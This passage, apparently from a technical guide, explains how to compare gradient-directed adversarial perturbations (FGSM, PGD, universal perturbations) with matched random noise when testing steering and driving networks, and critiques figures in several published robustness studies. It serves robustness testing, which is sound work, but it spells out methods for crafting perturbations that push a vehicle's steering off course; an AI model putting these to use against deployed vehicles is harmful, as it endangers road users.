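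This is good evidence for the √(d/m) rule, but the measurements only cover values of m from d down to d/100. Pure random noise (m = 1), the case that matters most for noise tests, appears only in an illustration with one photograph, where the predicted factor is about 400. The evidence on curvature is indirect. Curvature is hard to estimate in so many dimensions, so the team plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundaries. The slices were nearly flat except where the boundaries of different classes met, and their curvature was low enough to satisfy the condition for m around d/1,000.

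### Does the steering network fit?

The measurements by Wu and colleagues differ from the linear model in two ways. Their ratio fell steadily as ε grew, instead of staying constant, and it began at about 724, well above the ceiling of 491. Wu and colleagues do not explain why the ratio fell.

Dividing each deviation by its ε shows where the linear model fails. For the attack, the deviation per unit of ε dropped from 1.45 at ε = 0.1 to 0.48 at ε = 1, and then more slowly to 0.31 at ε = 8. For the noise, it stayed at about 0.0020 up to ε = 1 and rose to 0.0035 by ε = 8. Only the noise, therefore, behaved as it would in a linear model between the two smallest budgets. Above ε = 1, the attack's decrease and the noise's increase in deviation per unit of ε contributed about equally to the fall in the ratio.

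Curvature of the network's response could explain much of this. FGSM takes its signs from the gradient at the clean image, and as the step gets longer, the gradient changes and some of those signs become wrong. Curvature may affect the attack before it affects random noise. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a path in the FGSM direction crossed significantly more of these pieces than a path in a random direction.

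Curvature can also make noise stronger. The linear part of the noise's effect mostly cancels, but a curved response adds terms that contain s_i², which equals 1 for either sign, so the random signs do not make these terms cancel. The terms grow with the square of ε, so they matter more at large budgets.

The ratio of 724 at ε = 0.1 is harder to explain, because a linear approximation should work best for the smallest step. Rounding in the published table could lower the ratio only to about 580, which is still above the ceiling. For the ratio to be at or below the ceiling, the noise deviation would have to be at least 0.00029, which the table would show as 0.0003.

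Curvature could raise the ratio above 491 if the response in the FGSM direction steepened within the first tenth of a pixel unit, and the response would then have to flatten sharply before ε = 1. Nothing rules this out, but it would be an odd shape to assume just to support one number.

The ceiling also applies only if both perturbations act on the same images, and they may not have done so here. If the steering is more sensitive when the attacked car points at the verge, the attack's average would include larger gradients than the noise's. Gradients about 1.5 times as large would account for a ratio of 724, and 1.2 times could be enough once rounding is taken into account. It would not be surprising if gradients differed that much between road and verge.

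Preprocessing is a less likely explanation for the excess. Cropping, resizing and colour conversion are all nearly linear, so if both perturbations enter before these steps, the ceiling depends only on how many values they change, and cropping can only reduce the number that affect the model. A ratio of 580 would need at least 214,000 values, which is more than a camera image of the stated 160 × 320 size contains. Preprocessing could also produce the excess if the noise entered before resizing and the attack after it, because averaging neighbouring pixels would then weaken only the noise. Nothing in the paper suggests a larger image or different entry points.

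The noise draw may also be responsible. Wu and colleagues do not state whether they drew new signs for each frame. If they used the same pattern for every frame, and the gradient changed little between frames, a weak pattern would lower the average across all frames. About one pattern in three would be weak enough to raise a true ratio of 392 to a measured 724 or more.

Different frames or a reused noise pattern seem the most likely causes of the excess, but the published data are not enough to confirm this. Someone repeating the experiment could check with little extra work by recording ‖g‖₁ and ‖g‖₂ for every frame of a fixed recording. These two norms predict both deviations at small budgets, so a large mismatch between the predicted and measured values would suggest an error in the test or strong curvature.

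### Disputes over the cause of vulnerability

The cancellation argument explains why FGSM has more effect than noise of equal size, but it takes the gradient as given. It does not explain why a trained network is so sensitive that changing each pixel value by one unit can steer a car off the road. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), a survey, found no consensus on the cause of this sensitivity.

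Goodfellow and colleagues gave evidence against an earlier suspicion that deep networks were too nonlinear, with small pockets of error scattered among correct answers. They moved an image of one digit step by step along the FGSM direction and found wrong answers over a wide, unbroken range of ε. Images built to fool one network also often fool others. When a deep network and a simple linear-based classifier both misread such an image, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, which would be surprising if each had its own random pockets of error. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes the linear explanation as generally accepted.

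The strongest evidence here against the linear explanation comes from the 2019 study of linear pieces. According to the study, if the explanation were literally true, a clean image and its FGSM version would lie on the same piece. The study found them on different pieces, in unusually nonlinear directions, and concluded that the explanation's basic assumption is false. This refutes the strict version, but explaining the gap between FGSM and noise requires much less linearity. The output can rise fairly steadily along a path that crosses many pieces if their slopes are similar, so the number of pieces does not show how far the output departs from a straight line. For the steering network, the departure was large by ε = 1. The attack had about a third of the effect that a straight line from ε = 0.1 would predict, yet the FGSM-to-noise ratio was still 239.

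Fawzi and colleagues (2015) argue that classifiers are vulnerable to small, targeted changes when they are too inflexible for their task. Their example uses images that contain either a vertical or a horizontal line, and the images with vertical lines are also very slightly brighter. A linear classifier can sort them perfectly by brightness alone, but a tiny change in brightness then reverses its answer. A quadratic classifier can detect the direction of the line, and fooling it takes a much larger change. A steering network that relied on a faint difference in brightness between the two verges would have the same weakness as the linear classifier, even if it drove well on clean images.

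Their digit experiments support this account, since the most flexible classifier withstood perturbations four times as large as those the linear classifier could withstand. But flexibility alone is evidently not enough, because deep networks are very flexible and still fail. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a deep network can represent a function that resists attack, but ordinary training does nothing to make it learn one.

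The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) treats the problem as a mismatch between two linear rules, the one the classifier has learned and the true one. If the angle between them is large, a perturbation can push an image across the learned boundary without changing the correct answer, even when the image is further from the learned boundary than from the true one. In a steering model, the network may respond to patterns that have nothing to do with where the road goes, and FGSM changes those patterns along with the relevant ones.

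Averaging several models gave little protection against FGSM when Goodfellow and colleagues tested twelve digit classifiers trained from different random starting points. The averaged model misclassified 91.1% of the images aimed at the whole group and 87.9% of those aimed at just one member, which suggests that the networks shared many weaknesses. These networks were small, but the result gives little reason to expect that averaging a few similar steering networks would protect a car.

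## Setting the budget and drawing the random noise

In the cancellation argument, the noise compared with FGSM changes every pixel value by exactly ε. Many published tests use noise that is drawn in other ways but still described as having "the same ε" as the attack. Such noise can differ from the attack in overall size and average brightness, and preprocessing can remove more of the noise than of the attack, or the reverse. A tester therefore has to settle several details before running the test.

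### The norm and the noise distribution

Uniform noise changes each value by an amount drawn evenly from −ε to ε. Its L∞ norm is practically ε, but most of the changes are smaller. The average squared change is ε²/3, so the L2 norm is 1/√3, or about 58%, of FGSM's. The table shows what "ε = 8" on the 0–255 scale can mean for an image of 160 × 320 × 3 values.

| Perturbation | Largest change | L2 norm | L2 norm relative to FGSM | Average shift in brightness |
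|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 8 | 3,135 | 100% | depends on the gradient |
| Random sign noise | 8 | 3,135 | 100% | 0 |
| Uniform, −8 to 8 | 8 | 1,810 | 58% | 0 |
| Uniform, 0 to 8 | 8 | 1,810 | 58% | +4 |
| Gaussian, σ = 8 | about 37 | 3,135 | 100% | 0 |
| Gaussian, σ = 8, cut off at ±8 | 8 | 2,252 | 72% | 0 |

In a linear model, the effect of independent noise with zero mean is proportional to its L2 norm. If Wu and colleagues had used uniform noise at ε = 1, their ratio would have been about 414 instead of 239, with the same network and the same attack.

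In *BadWAM*, Li, Yang and Wang (2026) compared random noise with an attack on robot-arm controllers. One controller completed 71.0% of its tasks under uniform noise within the attack's L∞ budget and 61.5% under the attack. An attack that used its full budget at every value would have had 1.73 times the L2 norm of the noise, so part of the gap may come from the difference in size.

Gaussian noise is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, so its values are unbounded. Among 153,600 draws with σ = 8, the largest is typically around 37, far above an L∞ budget of 8. Clipping the draws to ±8 keeps the noise within the budget, but it sets about a third of the values to exactly ±8 and reduces the L2 norm by 28%.

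*Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) tested a network that plays Pong with noise drawn from 0 to β. Such noise also brightens the whole image by β/2. This brightening makes up three quarters of the noise's squared size, and it does not cancel as random signs do. A test with such noise therefore mostly measures the network's response to brightness. For example, if all gradient entries in a linear model are equal in size, with 51% positive and 49% negative, the brightening moves the output about 17 times as far as the random part does on average.

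Random sign noise is the safest choice for calculating a ratio of effects, because it matches FGSM in both norms. Gaussian noise suits tests of how often ordinary camera noise causes a failure, but the gradient-directed perturbation in that comparison should have an L2 limit too.

### Pixel units and the point of injection

The next table converts budgets between the common pixel scales. The L2 columns apply when all 153,600 values change by ε.

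| ε, scale 0 to 255 | ε, scale 0 to 1 | ε, scale −1 to 1 | L2 norm, scale 0 to 255 | L2 norm, scale 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0039 | 0.0078 | 392 | 1.54 |
| 2 | 0.0078 | 0.0157 | 784 | 3.07 |
| 4 | 0.0157 | 0.0314 | 1,568 | 6.15 |
| 8 | 0.0314 | 0.0627 | 3,135 | 12.3 |
| 16 | 0.0627 | 0.1255 | 6,271 | 24.6 |

Li and colleagues set ε = 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1, which they describe as approximately 8/255 of the original range. The exact figure is 7.65/255. Misreading 0.06 as a value on the 0–1 scale would give 15.3/255, twice the true budget.

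Some software also subtracts an average from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 0.225 on the 0–1 scale, a budget of 0.03 on the resulting values is only 1.7 levels of the original image. The channels usually have different standard deviations, so the same ε applied after this step allows a different change in red, green and blue.

The tester also has to decide where to add the perturbation. Noise added to the camera frame passes through cropping, resizing and colour conversion, as a real camera fault would, while noise added to the first layer's input tests only the network. Either choice is defensible as long as the tester adds the noise and the attack at the same point.

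Even then, cropping can cause a mismatch. The gradient is zero for any pixel that the software cuts away, and the sign function in common numerical libraries returns zero for zero. FGSM therefore leaves those pixels unchanged, while random sign noise changes them.

### Clipping and rounding

Pixel values must stay between 0 and 255, so software clips any value outside that range. In the formula that Li and colleagues use, the budget limits the perturbation before clipping, so the final change may be smaller. Clipping also shifts the average brightness. In a white sky, it removes the half of random sign noise that would brighten pixels, so the sky darkens by ε/2 on average. Strong noise brightens dark images. Gaussian noise with σ = 70 raises a pixel of value 40 by about 12 levels on average, because clipping removes much of the downward change.

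Converting pixel values to whole numbers changes them further. *DMS* (2024) lists three ways software does this: rounding up, cutting off the decimals, and rounding to the nearest integer. With Li and colleagues' budget of 7.65 levels, rounding to the nearest integer turns a change of ±7.65 into ±8, slightly over budget. Cutting off the decimals gives +7 or −8, which darkens the image by half a level on average.

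A worse error can occur at ε = 1. If limited precision makes the computer store the change as 0.999999, cutting off the decimals of the new pixel values removes every increase but keeps every decrease at one full level, so half the perturbation is lost and the rest darkens the picture.

Rounding can also make noise larger. Uniform noise between −1 and 1 has a root mean square change of 0.58 per value. After rounding to the nearest integer, half the values don't change and the others change by a full level, which raises the root mean square change to 0.71.

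*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports how often rounding erased a perturbation. Its attack had an L∞ budget of 8/255 and produced 120,000 images, saved with 8 bits per value. Of these, 7,370 (6.1%) were identical to the clean image, 7,042 of them because rounding had removed the whole change. The paper also gives perturbation sizes measured from the saved files, which are better evidence than the budget alone.

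The clean image should go through the same conversion as the perturbed one. Otherwise, the difference between them includes an unintended rounding error. *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) points out that the pattern of this error follows the local brightness of the image, so the error is correlated and closer to an adversarial perturbation than independent noise is.

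### A full matching for one image

Suppose a tester has an 8-bit frame of 160 × 320 × 3 values, a budget of 8 levels, and software that cuts off the top 60 rows before the image reaches the network. The tester adds the perturbation to the full frame, before this crop.

The network never receives the top 60 rows, so their 57,600 values have zero gradient. FGSM changes only the other 96,000 values, so its perturbation has an L2 norm of 8 × √96,000 = 2,479. Sign noise over the whole frame would have an L2 norm of 3,135, about 26% more, although the extra noise cannot affect the steering. Drawing signs only for the lower 100 rows gives the noise the same L2 norm as FGSM's perturbation.

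Now suppose that 6,000 of the remaining values are already at 255 and all the others are at least 8 away from either limit. Clipping removes about 3,000 of the noise's changes and lowers its L2 norm to 2,440. If the gradient is positive at 5,000 of those 6,000 values, clipping leaves the FGSM perturbation that steers right with an L2 norm of 2,413 and the one that steers left with 2,466. The three norms still agree to within about 2%. Rounding makes no difference, because every change is a whole number of levels.

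A frame with a large overexposed sky could give a bigger mismatch. To check, the tester can subtract the clean frame from the perturbed one after all conversions and compute both norms of the difference.

### Fresh noise or one fixed pattern

Drawing new noise for every frame imitates a camera's electronic noise, which changes from one exposure to the next. Using one pattern for the whole drive is closer to a dead pixel or dirt on the lens, and is also the better match for a universal perturbation.

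Drawing fresh noise for each frame and reusing one fixed pattern need different amounts of testing. In a linear model, the effect of a random draw has a standard deviation of about 76% of its mean. Averaging over 800 fresh draws reduces the uncertainty in the mean to about 3%. If 800 similar frames share one fixed pattern, they amount to little more than one draw, so the uncertainty stays close to 76%. Using 30 fixed patterns would reduce it to about 14%.

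Testers can also get a fixed pattern by accident. Software generates random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so a program that resets to the same seed before each frame adds the same noise to every frame. Testers can avoid this by computing each frame's seed from a run number and the frame number. Reusing the run number then reproduces each frame's noise, even if the computer processes the frames in a different order.

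### Why pixel noise is a poor stand-in for camera faults

Most camera faults change neighbouring pixels together. *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) applies twelve kinds of degradation to ten driving clips at five severities. Four belong to the weather group (fog, rain, snow and glare), four to the optical group (motion blur, defocus, an obstructed lens and low light), and four to the sensor group (sensor noise, overexposure, underexposure and JPEG compression). Only sensor noise is plain Gaussian noise added at each pixel.

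Correlation between pixels in the noise changes the size of its effect even when both norms match. Suppose the noise has one random sign for each block of 8 × 8 pixels, across all three colours. It then has 800 independent signs instead of 153,600. If the gradient also keeps one sign within each block, this noise moves a linear model's output about 14 times as far as independent noise does. If the gradient's sign alternates within each block, the contributions cancel and the noise may have almost no effect. A tester can't determine from independent noise alone which case applies to a given network.

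Faults also remove information. Fog lowers the contrast between a lane marking and the road, and blur spreads the marking into its surroundings. Dead pixels stay in the same place in every frame, while compression errors depend on the image. A network that tolerates a lot of independent noise could still fail to detect the lane in fog.

*RoboDriveVLM* (2025) blends simulated fog, snow and rain into driving images and tests motion blur, brightness and darkness. *PriorEye* (2026) uses transparent overlays captured from a real camera to reproduce faults such as fingerprints and handprints on the lens. Their realistic shape matters more for simulating a smear than any norm does. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists Gaussian noise, along with dense fog and brightness changes, as a condition that can sharply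 increase a driving model's errors.

Faults at the same severity level can differ in size. Aher's levels run from 0.08 to 0.75 on a normalised scale, but fog and noise at level 3 may have different L2 norms. A ranking of faults at equal severity therefore depends on how the dataset's designer set each scale.

### Unmatched noise on a robot arm

In *When Alignment Fails*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of noise on OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model that controlled a simulated robot arm. OpenVLA is not a driving model, but the experiment shows how hard unmatched noise is to interpret. The last column below estimates the root mean square change per pixel value (the L2 norm divided by √d) on the 0–255 scale, before clipping.

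| Noise | Published setting | Failure rate | Estimated change per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | σ = 30 | 48.46% | 30 |
| Salt-and-pepper | 0.02 | 84.87% | 18 to 25, if 2% of pixels turn black or white |
| Speckle | a = 0.3 | 53.81% | 38 for a mid-grey image |
| Uniform | σ = 250 | 51.67% | unclear |

In their discussion, Yan and colleagues give the failure rate under speckle noise, which scales each pixel's value by a random factor, as 83.3%. Their results table gives 53.81%, which must be the correct figure because the four task categories average about 54%. The 83.3% seems to come from the row above, where it is the salt-and-pepper result for long tasks.

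Yan and colleagues chose what they call mid-level settings for each type of noise, without matching the noise sizes in any norm. The uniform setting makes little sense as printed, because uniform noise with a standard deviation of 250 would range from about −433 to 433, well beyond the pixel scale. Such noise would ruin almost any image, yet the failure rate was only three points higher than for Gaussian noise. The 250 may be a misprint or refer to a differently defined parameter.

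Yan and colleagues conclude that localised, high-frequency changes disrupt the model far more than smoothly distributed noise. With the corrected figure, the speckle result no longer supports this conclusion. Gaussian noise at each pixel is also high-frequency, so frequency can hardly explain the salt-and-pepper result. The size of the individual changes may explain it better. Salt-and-pepper noise probably had a smaller L2 norm than the Gaussian noise, but it changed some pixels by more than a hundred levels.

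The size of the noise that reached the model is also uncertain. The software shrank the camera images from 768 pixels square to 224 before the model encoded them, and the main text does not specify whether the noise was added before or after this step. If it was added before, and the software averaged neighbouring pixels, σ = 30 would have fallen to about 9.

The results table also has no failure rate for clean images, so readers can't tell how many failures the noise caused. The percentages could come from as few as 42, 30, 42 and 24 runs in the four categories. If the totals were that small, the five-point difference between Gaussian and speckle noise could easily be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the 36-point gap between Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise.

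### "Lost in Fog": eight conditions on a driving model

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) of NVIDIA ran a larger test on Alpamayo R1, a driving model with 10 billion weights. The model takes images from several cameras, predicts 64 positions, called waypoints, over the next 6.4 seconds, and writes a short explanation of its plan. They used 1,996 recorded scenarios and applied each condition to all camera views at once.

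They measured the average displacement error, the mean distance between the predicted waypoints and the path the vehicle took. They also compared each perturbed plan with the model's plan on clean images.

| Condition | Average displacement error | Explanations that changed | Plans that deviated by more than "5 m" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.00 m | | |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 10 | 2.01 m | 18.1% | 18.8% |
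| Gaussian noise, σ = 30 | 2.07 m | 35.0% | 48.5% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 50 | 2.16 m | 45.4% | 61.0% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 70 | 2.30 m | 52.7% | 70.6% |
| Brightness × 0.4 | 2.06 m | 39.0% | 51.7% |
| Brightness × 1.6 | 2.06 m | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Light fog | 2.06 m | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Heavy fog | 2.09 m | 33.8% | 47.3% |

The noise in this study is strong by the standards of adversarial testing. Even the mildest level, σ = 10, has a larger L2 norm per pixel value than the strongest perturbation Wu and colleagues used, at ε = 8. Noise at σ = 10 had no statistically significant effect on the average error.

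A perturbation's size again predicts its effect poorly when comparing different types. Multiplying brightness by 0.4 removes 60% of every pixel value. For an image whose pixel values have a root mean square of 117, this change has the same L2 norm as Gaussian noise with σ = 70. But darkening added 0.05 m to the average error, while the noise added 0.30 m.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj's formula takes the L2 norm over all 64 waypoints together, so a plan reaches the threshold in the "5 m" column if every waypoint moves by 5/√64, or about 0.63 m. A shift of that size is not sufficient for a multi-lane departure at highway speed, although they describe a 5 m deviation that way. Their averages also show that the deviation is not a typical distance per waypoint. Its mean over all conditions works out at about 10 m, while two plans that are on average 2.0 and 2.3 m from the true path can be at most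 4.3 m apart on average. The 70.6% figure shows that the noise often changed the plan, but not that the vehicle would have left its lane.

The small rise in average error also understates how much the plans changed. A plan that shifts to one side may move either closer to the true path or further from it, and these changes partly cancel in the average. This could explain why an increase proportional to σ² fits the results better than a straight line. Priyadershi and Frtunikj fit a line with a slope of 0.0048 m per unit of σ, but warn that four noise levels are limited evidence. Their line gives a clean error of 1.94 m, below the measured 2.00 m. A σ² curve scaled to match the 0.30 m increase at σ = 70 predicts increases of 0.15 m at σ = 50 and 0.06 m at σ = 30, close to the measured 0.15 and 0.07 m.

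Alpamayo R1 chooses its words partly at random. The researchers reset the seed before each run and argue that random sampling therefore does not contribute to the changes in explanations. Resetting the seed makes each run repeatable, but a tiny change in the image can still change one randomly chosen word and, with it, the rest of the output. At σ = 10, 18.1% of explanations changed. Running the clean images again with a different seed would show how many of those changes could come from random sampling.

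The study tests no gradient-directed perturbations, so it gives no ratio of their effects to those of random noise. Priyadershi and Frtunikj deliberately left out such attacks because fog and glare occur in routine driving and bear directly on safety certification. They acknowledge that their perturbations are synthetic and independent from frame to frame, and that the test is open-loop.

### What to record

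Aher stores the settings that produced each degraded clip, such as the rain's density and angle, in a data file beside the videos. A noise test needs a similar record. The entries below describe the noise in the matched example above.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Image | 160 × 320 × 3, 8 bits per value, scale 0–255, colour order red-green-blue |
| Distribution | +ε or −ε with equal probability, independent for every pixel value |
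| Budget | L∞, ε = 8 levels (0.0314 on the 0–1 scale) |
| Region | lower 100 rows |
| Point of injection | camera frame, before cropping, resizing and colour conversion |
| Clipping and rounding | clip to 0–255, round to nearest, same steps for the clean frame |
| Change over time | new noise for each frame, seed built from run number and frame number |
| Software | name and version of the random number generator and image library |
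| Measured size | L∞ = 8, L2 = 2,440, average shift −0.25 levels, 3% of values in the region unchanged |
| Model | version of the weights, plus the seed and sampling settings if outputs are partly random |

For a model with several cameras, the record should also specify whether they share one noise pattern. Saving a few clean and perturbed frames lets another tester check the code against real output. These frames need to be in a lossless format such as PNG, because JPEG and most video formats alter pixel-level noise.

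## Computing the gradient-directed perturbation and checking its strength

A gradient-directed test searches for the strongest perturbation within the budget, but the search can miss it. When it does, the tester records a small deviation, just as they would for a robust model. A tester who has the model's weights and tests it on recorded images therefore needs evidence that the search worked, as well as the deviation it found.

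### Choosing what to maximise

The objective is the number that the search makes as large as possible. A model with one steering output offers three natural choices.

| Objective | Quantity to maximise |
|---|---|
| Push right | f(x + δ) |
| Push left | −f(x + δ) |
| Distance from the clean output | (f(x + δ) − f(x))² |

None of them contains the true steering angle. The test doesn't need that angle because it measures how far the output moves from the model's own clean output.

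A tester with recordings of human steering y could maximise (f(x + δ) − y)² instead, but this makes a worse test. The gradient of that objective is 2(f(x + δ) − y) times the gradient of f, so a search that starts from the clean image pushes the output in the direction the model already errs. If the clean output is slightly too far left, the search pushes it further left, even where a push to the right would have moved the steering more. If the clean output exactly equals y, the gradient is zero and the search can't move from the clean image.

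The simplest sound procedure is to push the model's output right and left in separate runs and report both deviations. The output furthest from f(x) lies either above or below it, so the larger deviation is also the greatest distance from f(x) that the runs found. If a model outputs a path, the tester can treat one number from it, such as the sideways position of the last waypoint, as f.

### FGSM on four pixels

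The toy model takes four grey pixels as input, with weights 0.003, −0.001, 0.002 and −0.004, and it outputs 0.520 for the image (120, 80, 200, 40). Pushing the output left with ε = 2 takes four steps.

1. Compute the gradient, which for a linear model is the list of weights.
2. Take the signs: +, −, +, −.
3. Reverse them, because the push is to the left, and multiply by ε. The perturbation is (−2, +2, −2, +2).
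4. Add it to the image, which gives (118, 82, 198, 42), check that every value lies between 0 and 255, and run the model.

The new output is 0.354 − 0.082 + 0.396 − 0.168 = 0.500. No perturbation within the budget lowers it further. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM also gives the most damaging perturbation within an L∞ budget for logistic regression, a classifier built on one weighted sum. Their logistic regression model misclassified 1.6% of handwritten threes and sevens, and FGSM at a quarter of the pixel range raised this to 99%.

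FGSM loses this guarantee when the model's response is not linear. Suppose that raising pixel 3 increases the toy's output only up to a value of 201, and that every further level lowers the output by 0.002. The gradient at the clean image still has a plus sign for pixel 3, so FGSM pushing right moves the pixel to 202, and the last level cancels the pixel's contribution. The output rises by 0.016, whereas a perturbation that stopped pixel 3 at 201 would have raised it by 0.018.

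### PGD: small steps and a return to the budget

Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient as it goes. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* credits the method to Madry and colleagues, who regarded an older procedure, the basic iterative method, as essentially the same thing. For a push to the right under an L∞ budget, each step is

$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \text{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\Big(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x f(x+\delta^{(k)})\big)\Big),$$

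where α is the step size. The clipping is the projection: it cuts any change larger than ε back to ε. Under an L2 budget, the step follows the gradient divided by its own length, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation if it has become too long. In both cases the software must also keep the pixel values between 0 and 255.

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives a random point within the budget as the usual starting point. The table shows one run that pushes right on the original toy model, with ε = 2 and α = 1.

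| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | +1.5 | −0.5 | −2 | +1 | −0.0030 |
| Step 1 | +2 | −1.5 | −1 | 0 | +0.0055 |
| Step 2 | +2 | −2 | 0 | −1 | +0.0120 |
| Step 3 | +2 | −2 | +1 | −2 | +0.0180 |
| Step 4 | +2 | −2 | +2 | −2 | +0.0200 |

In step 1, pixel 1 moved to +2.5 and the projection brought it back to +2. Pixel 3 started at the wrong end of its range and took all four steps to cross it. With a random start, the number of steps times the step size should therefore be at least 2ε. Ten steps of 0.25 levels can move a value by at most 2.5 levels, which leaves most of a budget of 8 unused.

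On the bent toy model, when PGD starts from the clean image and takes steps of 0.5, pixel 3 is at 201 after four steps and the output has risen by the full 0.018. Very large steps would jump back and forth across the bend. *WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) describes iterative attacks without restarts as highly sensitive to the step size and proposes drawing the step size at random. A more common remedy is to run PGD from several random starts and keep the best result for each image. The software should also keep the strongest perturbation from each run, which is not always the one from the last step.

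### Why the distance objective needs a random start

The gradient of the distance objective is

$$2\,\big(f(x+\delta)-f(x)\big)\,\nabla_x f(x+\delta).$$

At the clean image δ is zero, so the bracket and the gradient are both zero. FGSM therefore adds nothing to the image, and PGD starting from there never moves, however many steps it takes. The measured deviation is exactly zero on every frame and at every budget. Using the absolute difference instead of the square doesn't help, because its slope is undefined at zero and the usual software sets it to zero there.

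A random start removes the problem. *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) describes the standard random start, which adds uniform noise between −ε and ε. This noise shifts the output slightly, and following the gradient then moves it further in the same direction. In the run above, the random start lowered the toy model's output by 0.003, so the distance objective would have continued to the left and finished at −0.020. The direction depends on chance. If left and right are equally likely, ten starts all go the same way on about one frame in 512, and two starts do so on half of the frames. Separate runs that push left and right are certain to search both directions, and they can start from the clean image.

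### Looking for the smallest perturbation

Instead of fixing the budget and measuring the deviation, a tester can look for a small perturbation that causes a large error. Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues did this in *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* by minimising

$$\|\delta\|_2 - c\,\big(f(x+\delta)-y\big)^2,$$

where y is the true steering value and the constant c sets how much a larger error is worth. They chose c = 100 by a binary search and attacked 100 images from a Udacity driving dataset.

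Half of the perturbations had an L2 norm of 0.05 or less, and 90% stayed below 0.57, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The images were 128 pixels square, so a norm of 0.57 spread evenly over an image changes each value by about two thirds of one level on the 0–255 scale. A norm of 0.05 spread evenly changes each value by about 0.06 of a level, which rounding in an ordinary image file would erase. The squared error grew by a factor of 2.4 or less on half the images, more than 20 on a tenth of them, and 69 at most.

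The factor of 69 overstates the attack's effect because it comes from dividing by very small errors. The largest squared error on any clean test image was 0.002, far below the 0.03 that Chernikova and colleagues report for the model as a whole. In their printed example, the predicted angle moved from −4.25 to −2.25 degrees. The squared error after the attack is 0.05 in the caption, but the maximum over all images is 0.014 in the text. The angles are consistent with the figure in the text. Steering values in this dataset are angles divided by 25, so a change of two degrees is 0.08. Adding that to the clean error of 0.04 gives 0.12, whose square is 0.014.

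The objective also shares a weakness with any other objective that contains the true angle. Its gradient is proportional to the model's error on the unperturbed frame, so it is smallest on the frames where the model steers best.

In the same paper, Chernikova and colleagues attacked two networks that classified the road as left, straight or right. Every attack on the Epoch model succeeded with an L2 norm of 0.82, while the NVIDIA-type network needed 121.01. They suggest that the NVIDIA-type network was more robust because it was more complex. But a norm of 121 on the 0–1 scale would change each pixel value by about 139 levels on the 0–255 scale, and the published images look almost unaltered. If the norm was computed on the 0–255 scale, it equals 0.47 on the 0–1 scale, and the NVIDIA-type network was the easier of the two to fool.

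A minimum-size search suits a tester who has a failure threshold and wants to find the smallest perturbation that crosses it. Running PGD at a series of budgets gives much the same information and is easier for a reader to check.

### One perturbation for a whole drive, and for two outputs

A universal perturbation has to work on every frame, so the search adds up the objective over all of them. Zhang and colleagues gave each frame the loss

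$$L = \frac{1}{\beta}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d}{\beta}\big(f(x+\delta)-f(x)\big)\Big),$$

where d is +1 for a push to the right and −1 for a push to the left, and β = 2. Minimising it moves the output in the chosen direction. Its gradient is not zero at the clean image, so the search could start from an empty perturbation. The software took five frames at a time, averaged their gradients, made a small step, clipped the pattern to the budget and went through the clip 250 times.

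The sign d matters more for a universal perturbation than for a single image. Under a distance objective, one pattern can score well by pushing some frames left and others right. Zhang and colleagues suspect that DeepBillboard, an earlier method they used for comparison, has this fault. It was supposed to steer the MotionTransformer network to the right on seven real driving videos, but in three of them it moved the average steering to the left.

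UniAda targets steering and acceleration at once. It adds the two losses with weights that start equal, then shifts weight towards whichever output is responding more slowly. On the CILRS network, this gave average errors of 29.2 degrees in steering and 22.3 km/h in speed, compared with 22.2 degrees and 21.9 km/h when both weights were fixed at one half.

Two results from Zhang and colleagues show how hard it is to know whether a search has found the maximum. Their attack on steering alone reached 23.7 degrees, while their joint attack reached 29.2 degrees. The steering-only attack could have used the same pattern as the joint attack, so its true maximum is at least 29.2 degrees and its search stopped too early. The joint search may have stopped too early as well. Zhang and colleagues take the difference between the results as a sign that the two goals complement each other, and the goals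 may well help each other during the search.

The FGSM result is stranger because FGSM moved the steering by only 1.0 degree, despite computing a new perturbation for every frame at the same budget. A per-frame attack could use the universal perturbation on every frame, so the largest steering change it can achieve is at least as large. The objective probably explains the small change. Zhang and colleagues ran FGSM on the equally weighted sum of the steering and acceleration losses, and FGSM applies only one set of signs to each frame. If acceleration had the larger gradient, it determined most of those signs. FGSM's 10.8 km/h change in speed fits this explanation, as does a plotted UniAda run in which the acceleration error rose long before the steering error. The 1.0 degree result is therefore weak evidence about a single step aimed only at steering.

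### Searching without gradients

A tester can also change the image, run the model and keep the change if the output moved in the intended direction. Square Attack, one of the tests in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), does this with randomly placed squares of pixels. Other methods estimate the gradient from small differences in the output. Estimating it one input value at a time would take at least 153,600 extra runs of the model for one 160 × 320 colour image, whereas software with access to the weights computes the whole gradient in one forward and one backward pass.

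When the model's weights are available, gradient-free search is a slow way to run the main test, but it is a useful check because it still works when the gradient is wrong.

### How a weak search produces a false pass

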